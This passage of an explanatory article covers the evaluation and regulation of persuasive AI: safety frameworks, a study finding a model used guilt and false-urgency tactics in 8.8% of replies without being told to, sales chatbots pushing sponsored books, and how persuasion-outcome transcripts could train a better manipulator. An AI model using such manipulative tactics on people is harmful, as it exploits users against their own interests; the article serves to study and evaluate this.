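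The ban probably would not cover the chatbots that promoted sponsored books, because each reader lost at most a few dollars. A chatbot that used the same tactics to sell unsuitable pensions would be much more likely to break the law.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses whether a model is capable of systematically changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

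Akbulut and colleagues argue that evaluators should also count manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. One reason is that a developer can observe a model's tactics before release but can't observe the harm it will later cause. In their policy experiments, 8.8% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, even when nobody had told it to manipulate, compared with 30.3% when it had been told to. An outcome-based test could give both versions a similar score, because they were about equally effective at getting people to act.

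Each of these definitions therefore needs different evidence. An opinion survey can't establish significant harm, a count of donations can't show which tactics produced them, and a count of tactics can't show whether anyone lost money.

### Data that could train a better persuader

The data needed to check a persuasive model could also be used to build one. If a transcript records how much the listener gave, an evaluator can use it to learn which tactics work, and a developer can use it to reward them. The reward model that made Llama more persuasive, for instance, was built from conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues had collected for research.

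The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't share such transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues say this is because the transcripts often contain personal data, and because ones labelled with persuasion outcomes could be used to train persuasive models. They released 24 example conversations and the data and code needed to reproduce their results. Outsiders can therefore check the statistics but can't search the full set of conversations for tactics the researchers missed.

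Google DeepMind's researchers have been more open and say they aim to release their data to support other evaluations. Withholding transcripts also does little to stop companies that collect their own. Javo's developer already had sales conversations to train on, and any large shop with a chatbot can link what the chatbot said to what customers bought. The restriction mainly affects people without customers, including small-scale manipulators but also most academics and independent evaluators.
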